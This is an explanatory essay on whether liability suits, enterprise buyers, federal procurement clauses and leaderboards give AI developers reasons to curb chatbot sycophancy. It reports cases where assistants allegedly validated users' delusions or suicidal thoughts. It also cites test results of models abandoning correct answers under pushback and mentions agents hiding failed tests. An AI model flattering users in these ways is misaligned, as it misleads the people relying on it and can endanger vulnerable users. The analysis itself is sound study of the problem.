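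No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several unsettled questions, including whether a chatbot is a product, which product liability law covers, or a service, which it doesn't. The rulings so far are mostly procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but decided only that it didn't duplicate another case over the same deaths. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). An earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, survived an attempt to dismiss it and then settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product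 Liability Claims*.

OpenAI also disputes who is to blame. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, say that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI replied in court that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Even after a death, and with a complete record of what the assistant wrote, it may be far from certain that the developer takes the blame.

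Such late and uncertain blame can still deter a developer if the resulting loss is large enough. Suppose that g = 10, δ = 0.8, and only one harmful answer in a thousand leads to a successful claim, two years later. The loss would then have to exceed about 15,600, compared with the 100 assumed earlier, for candour to be the better choice. Damages for dozens of deaths, together with penalties in nine states, might conceivably reach that scale.

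They would mainly give a developer a reason to recognise people in danger, which OpenAI has worked on since 2025. The café owner shows no sign of distress and is in a very good mood, so a safeguard that looks for a crisis has nothing to detect.

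## Enterprise customers: what they pay for and whether it changes the product

Lawsuits give developers a reason to protect people in crisis, but customers who spend far larger sums may have more influence over whether the café owner gets honest advice about a second shop. Businesses now provide most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's income, and a bank that wants accurate analysis can pay for it. The café owner would benefit if businesses chose assistants for their candour and developers then gave consumers the same assistant.

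### How much of the income comes from businesses

Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus a company files with US regulators before first selling shares to the public. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion in the same period of 2025, according to The Indian Express (2026). About 80% of this came from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million each.

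The proportions were similar in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on an earlier confidential draft, puts that year's revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, about $3.8 billion from usage and $789 million from subscriptions.

Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which works out to more than $1.5 billion each. Many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Anthropic would therefore have a much stronger reason to listen to a complaint about flattery from one of the five than from a subscriber.

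Usage-based revenue is only a rough guide to what businesses pay, though. It includes money from hobbyists and from start-ups that build consumer apps on Claude. Subscription revenue, meanwhile, includes money from some professionals who buy plans for work, such as Pro and Max, which Daily Sabah (2026) lists among Anthropic's paid tiers. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimated that enterprise customers accounted for roughly 80% of revenue. That matches the usage-based share, but the analyst may simply have counted usage-based revenue as enterprise revenue.

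OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its figures come from executives' remarks and leaks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, finance chief Sarah Friar said in August 2026 that OpenAI had started the year with 60% of its revenue coming from consumers and 40% from businesses, but that business revenue had since overtaken consumer revenue. Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reports that president Greg Brockman said in November that businesses now supplied most of its sales.

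Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income, making up 4–6% of total revenue that is running at about $50 billion a year. Friar said that ChatGPT's ads were earning at a rate of $3 billion a year just after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI told investors in April that it expected $100 billion from ads by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but a company that sells ads earns more when people come back more often, and flattery may help with that.

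Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026) reports that in December Brockman told staff revenue would be the company's most important business metric, ahead of weekly active users. Return visits had helped the flattering HH update win its A/B test in 2025, so giving them less weight could encourage candour. Brockman's target was "time-discounted revenue", which counts future income at less than its full value, much as the deterrence condition discounts L. But as advertising grows, return visits by free users will also bring in revenue.

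### What businesses choose on

Business customers can quickly shift their spending away from a developer. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an OpenRouter analysis of some 120,000 companies that use tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic received three-quarters of these companies' spending on the two developers at the start of 2026, but only about half by September. The exact figure is uncertain, since Ramp, which tracks a different sample of businesses, put Anthropic's share of spending on AI usage at 60.1% in early October.

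Switching is easy for businesses, whereas few investors could easily drop a rating agency before 2008. One reason is that many businesses already use both developers. JPMorgan Chase, for example, has arrangements with each. Others buy Claude through a cloud provider that also offers competing models. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) explains that customers of Google, Amazon and Microsoft can add Claude to their existing cloud accounts.

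The reasons businesses gave for switching had little to do with flattery. Brockman credited OpenAI's recovery to its coding tools and the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report in The Information that price cuts also drew software engineers to OpenAI. The blogger thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth that summer partly to users' dislike of its Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 models, and mentions problems with how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data.

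Opus 4.7 flattered people about their relationships roughly half as often as its predecessor. Nothing suggests that businesses disliked it for that reason, and most of them probably never asked it about a relationship. But the improvement evidently didn't make up for whatever they did dislike.

Businesses get some candour when they buy what they call capability. A coding agent that admits a test has failed is more useful than one that hides it, so a company that chooses the best coding agent partly chooses a candid one. Buyers are less likely to get candour this way in a strategy memo, because nobody runs a test on it. Some other work involves no one to flatter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume tasks such as processing invoices. A business that spends millions on such tasks needs the model to read the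 totals correctly, but may not care how it responds to a mistaken manager.

Many companies also find it hard to tell what they are getting for their money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own August 2026 report on business use found no statistically significant correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee. This doesn't prove that AI has no effect, since companies differ in many other ways. But a company that can't tell whether AI raises its revenue is unlikely to notice that an assistant agrees with its managers slightly too often.

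Charging by usage may reward a little flattery. If an agent goes along with a programmer's bad plan, the customer pays once for the agent to build the wrong thing and again for it to build the right one. A customer that watches its bills would eventually object, but some may not watch closely. Axios repeats a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

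The trade press treats sycophancy as a business problem. Computer Weekly's *How can enterprise AI be made less sycophantic?* warns that agreeable assistants can reinforce a company's mistaken assumptions. It mainly recommends training staff to verify an assistant's answers, and also calls for models that admit uncertainty and cite their sources. It doesn't suggest that companies test for flattery before they buy, and there seems to be no public survey of how many do.

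A bank could run such a test at little expense. It could take a hundred old lending decisions whose outcomes it knows and ask an assistant about each one twice, first as an employee who favours the loan and then as one who opposes it. The more often the assistant's verdict changed with the employee's opinion, the more sycophantic the assistant. Ordinary accuracy tests can't replace this, since Naveed and Fain's personas scored about equally on general knowledge but differed greatly in how readily they gave way.

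Developers could also spare buyers the work of testing for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's possible remedies include a public commitment to publish sycophancy test results before releasing each new model. Large customers could write that commitment into their contracts.

### The US government's demand for "truth-seeking" models

The US federal government, a very large buyer, has asked for truthful models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. A truth-seeking model answers truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis, puts accuracy and objectivity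 first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

A model that endorsed an official's false belief would break this rule. But as evidence of compliance, agencies only have to ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the vendor's own test scores for bias, honesty or accuracy. They don't have to ask whether the model gives way when a user disagrees with it. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

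The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes the contract clause the department wrote to meet these rules. Contractors must document where their system is unreliable, test it for bias and confirm every year that it still complies. If they fail to correct a serious problem, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. They must also give written notice before making changes likely to affect factual accuracy. A notice requirement like that would have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI said little about HH before releasing it.

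The department asks for bias tests that use prompt pairs where feasible. A tester writes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which political party they mention, and compares the answers. A sycophantic model could do well on such a test. If one employee writes that a tax cut will certainly help the economy and another writes that it will certainly do harm, a model that agrees with both has treated the two sides equally. To expose the flattery, the tester would have to ask the same factual question twice, changing only the user's stated opinion, and count any change in the answer as a fault.

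The March 2026 draft of a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their models followed the two principles. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that a June draft removed this qualification, so that contractors simply had to ensure compliance. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

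The GSA issued the final version of the clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes how the earlier principles were replaced by a single duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A vendor whose model flatters officials could probably argue that it had made reasonable efforts. Much of the rest of the clause, as summarised in MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, concerns the security of government data, including where contractors may store it and how quickly they must report a breach.

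But the government kept the right to run its own automated tests, including for truthfulness, and to suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This could matter more than all the paperwork. Under the June draft, officials could test without warning and keep their questions secret beforehand, making it hard for vendors to prepare a model. If the GSA tests the same way and includes users who push for a wrong answer, it would do something few private buyers seem to do.

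The same tests may cover "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. Critics in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) object that the clause doesn't define ideological content, that the requirement is unworkable and that officials could use it for political ends. The last objection bears directly on flattery, because a vendor that could lose its contracts over an answer officials dislike has a reason to give answers they like, whether or not these are true. As with newspapers, a buyer that judges truthfulness by its own beliefs can end up rewarding agreement.

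The government has also dropped a vendor for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that the GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes in early 2026, after a dispute with the Department of War in which Anthropic objected to letting the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The dispute would have given other developers more reason to focus on contract terms than on candour.

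### Leaderboards decided by votes

A business that doesn't test models itself may consult a public leaderboard. On LMArena, one of the best known, visitors type a message, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, it should win with probability

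1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

These ratings give a developer a public reputation. But the voters judge replies to their own messages, as did the ChatGPT users whose thumbs-up clicks helped produce HH.

Suppose that leaderboard voters favour the more agreeable reply by 10.6 percentage points, as raters did in one of the datasets studied by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. If there are no ties, a model that is always more agreeable than its rival but otherwise equally good would win 55.3% of the votes, which is worth about 37 rating points. With the 1.5-percentage-point preference found in another of the datasets, the advantage would be only about 5 rating points. Some of that advantage would be deserved, because agreement is often correct.

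Developers can tune a model for LMArena's voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick optimised for conversation, and it reached second place. Meta released a different version for others to use, which ranked far lower when LMArena added it. Being good at conversation isn't the same as flattering users, but a business that relied on the ranking would have chosen a model it couldn't get.

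Leaderboard operators could adjust scores for flattery, as they can for the length of replies, but they would need to know when agreement was justified, and votes don't record that. A business that chooses a model by its rating is therefore partly relying on the tastes of people who were chatting for free.

### Whether vendors with more business customers flatter less

If business customers discourage flattery, the developers that depend on them most should flatter least. Anthropic and OpenAI differed most clearly around the end of 2025, when over 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage and about 60% of OpenAI's came from consumers. Zhao and colleagues tested models from that period on financial questions, and the results don't clearly support the prediction. When a user disputed its answers, GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6 or 20 percentage points, depending on the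 version of the test, even though OpenAI depended more on consumers. When the user's profile pointed towards a wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.5 lost four points less than GPT-5.2, which is a small difference, and Google's and DeepSeek's models lost more than either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sells to businesses, lost 42 points in one version of the dispute test, more than twice Opus 4.5's worst loss in those tests. Such a large difference between two models from one company makes it hard to attribute the differences between companies to their customers.

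Conlon and Schwardmann's tests support the same conclusion, since they found no decline in sycophancy from 2024 onwards. Anthropic's revenue, most of it from businesses, grew from $386 million in 2024 to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. If business spending strongly discouraged flattery, some effect should have been visible in those years. It may have offset consumer pressure for more flattery, but that would be hard to distinguish from having no effect. Anthropic's own study of personal advice also found that Claude still flattered people about their relationships, despite the company's dependence on businesses.

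Even if Claude had been clearly more candid, its customers might not be the reason. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, before businesses were paying it much. Its revenue the following year was only $41 million. Its founders, former OpenAI researchers, set it up as a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to balance profit against the benefit to humanity. The same values could have led Anthropic both to study flattery and to avoid a business that depends on holding consumers' attention. Businesses that care about accuracy may also have chosen Claude because it was already candid.

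OpenAI began to penalise sycophancy in training after the scandal over GPT-4o, when consumers still supplied most of its revenue. GPT-5.2's resistance to pushback may be due more to that scandal than to pressure from business customers.

Following one company as its customers change would be more informative. Businesses supplied about 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 and more than half by the autumn. An outside group could give GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol the same tests to see whether the newer model is less sycophantic. But any improvement could also be a response to the growing number of lawsuits over the same months.

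### Selling candour and flattery separately

Business customers don't always reward accuracy, partly because those who buy an assistant often aren't those who use it. A purchasing department signs the contract, but when a developer charges by usage, its revenue depends on how much employees use the assistant. An analyst who is enthusiastic about a company may keep returning to an assistant that shares the enthusiasm, much as some fund managers welcomed generous credit ratings.

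This temptation is probably weakest where employees can check the work, as programmers can. It may be stronger in work that depends on judgment, such as a plan that a manager has already defended in public.

A business may also want an AI that is candid with its staff but flatters its customers. A clothes shop might prefer a chatbot that tells shoppers the jacket looks wonderful, and a company that sells an AI companion needs its users to feel liked. Developers may count both as enterprise customers, but like a bond issuer paying for a credit rating, they pay for answers that somebody else relies on. The shop has some reason for restraint, since disappointed shoppers return jackets, but the companion company may have very little.

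A developer can also sell different behaviour to different customers. Suppose instead that it offers everyone the same model, and that flattery raises its consumer revenue by 5% and lowers its business revenue by 5% (the figures are made up). If it earns 60 from consumers and 40 from businesses, flattery adds 3 and loses 2, so the developer gains from it. If the proportions are reversed, flattery adds 2 and loses 3, and the developer does better with a candid model. In that second case, business customers protect consumers, much as income from ordinary bonds could keep a rating agency honest about complex ones. OpenAI's revenue shifted toward businesses during 2026, although by less than in this example.

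The protection disappears if the developer can offer two versions. The developer can then flatter consumers and gain 2 without losing anything from businesses, which is profitable as long as the second version costs less than 2 to maintain. That version may cost very little, since Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot noticeably more sycophantic by adding one sentence to its instructions. Business customers can make such changes themselves, and the Office of Management and Budget's guidance lists customisable instructions among the features that agencies may ask for.

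Flattery that training has built into a model is harder to remove, which gives developers a reason to fix it once for everybody. Some improvements have spread this way. Training may have made Claude Opus 4.7 more candid about relationships, and Anthropic also sells that model to companies for writing code. GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI win back businesses in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI also retuned it for ChatGPT subscribers to be more reliable with facts.

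However, only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying customers in the third quarter of 2026. Only free users and those on the cheap Go plan see advertisements, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Both groups get GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-6 Sol, so the users who see advertisements now have a different model from most paying users.

So far, OpenAI hasn't used this separation to flatter free users more, and its October update made Luna less flattering. But if a later update made Luna more agreeable again, a bank using another model would have no reason to notice, and a café owner on the free plan would probably like it.
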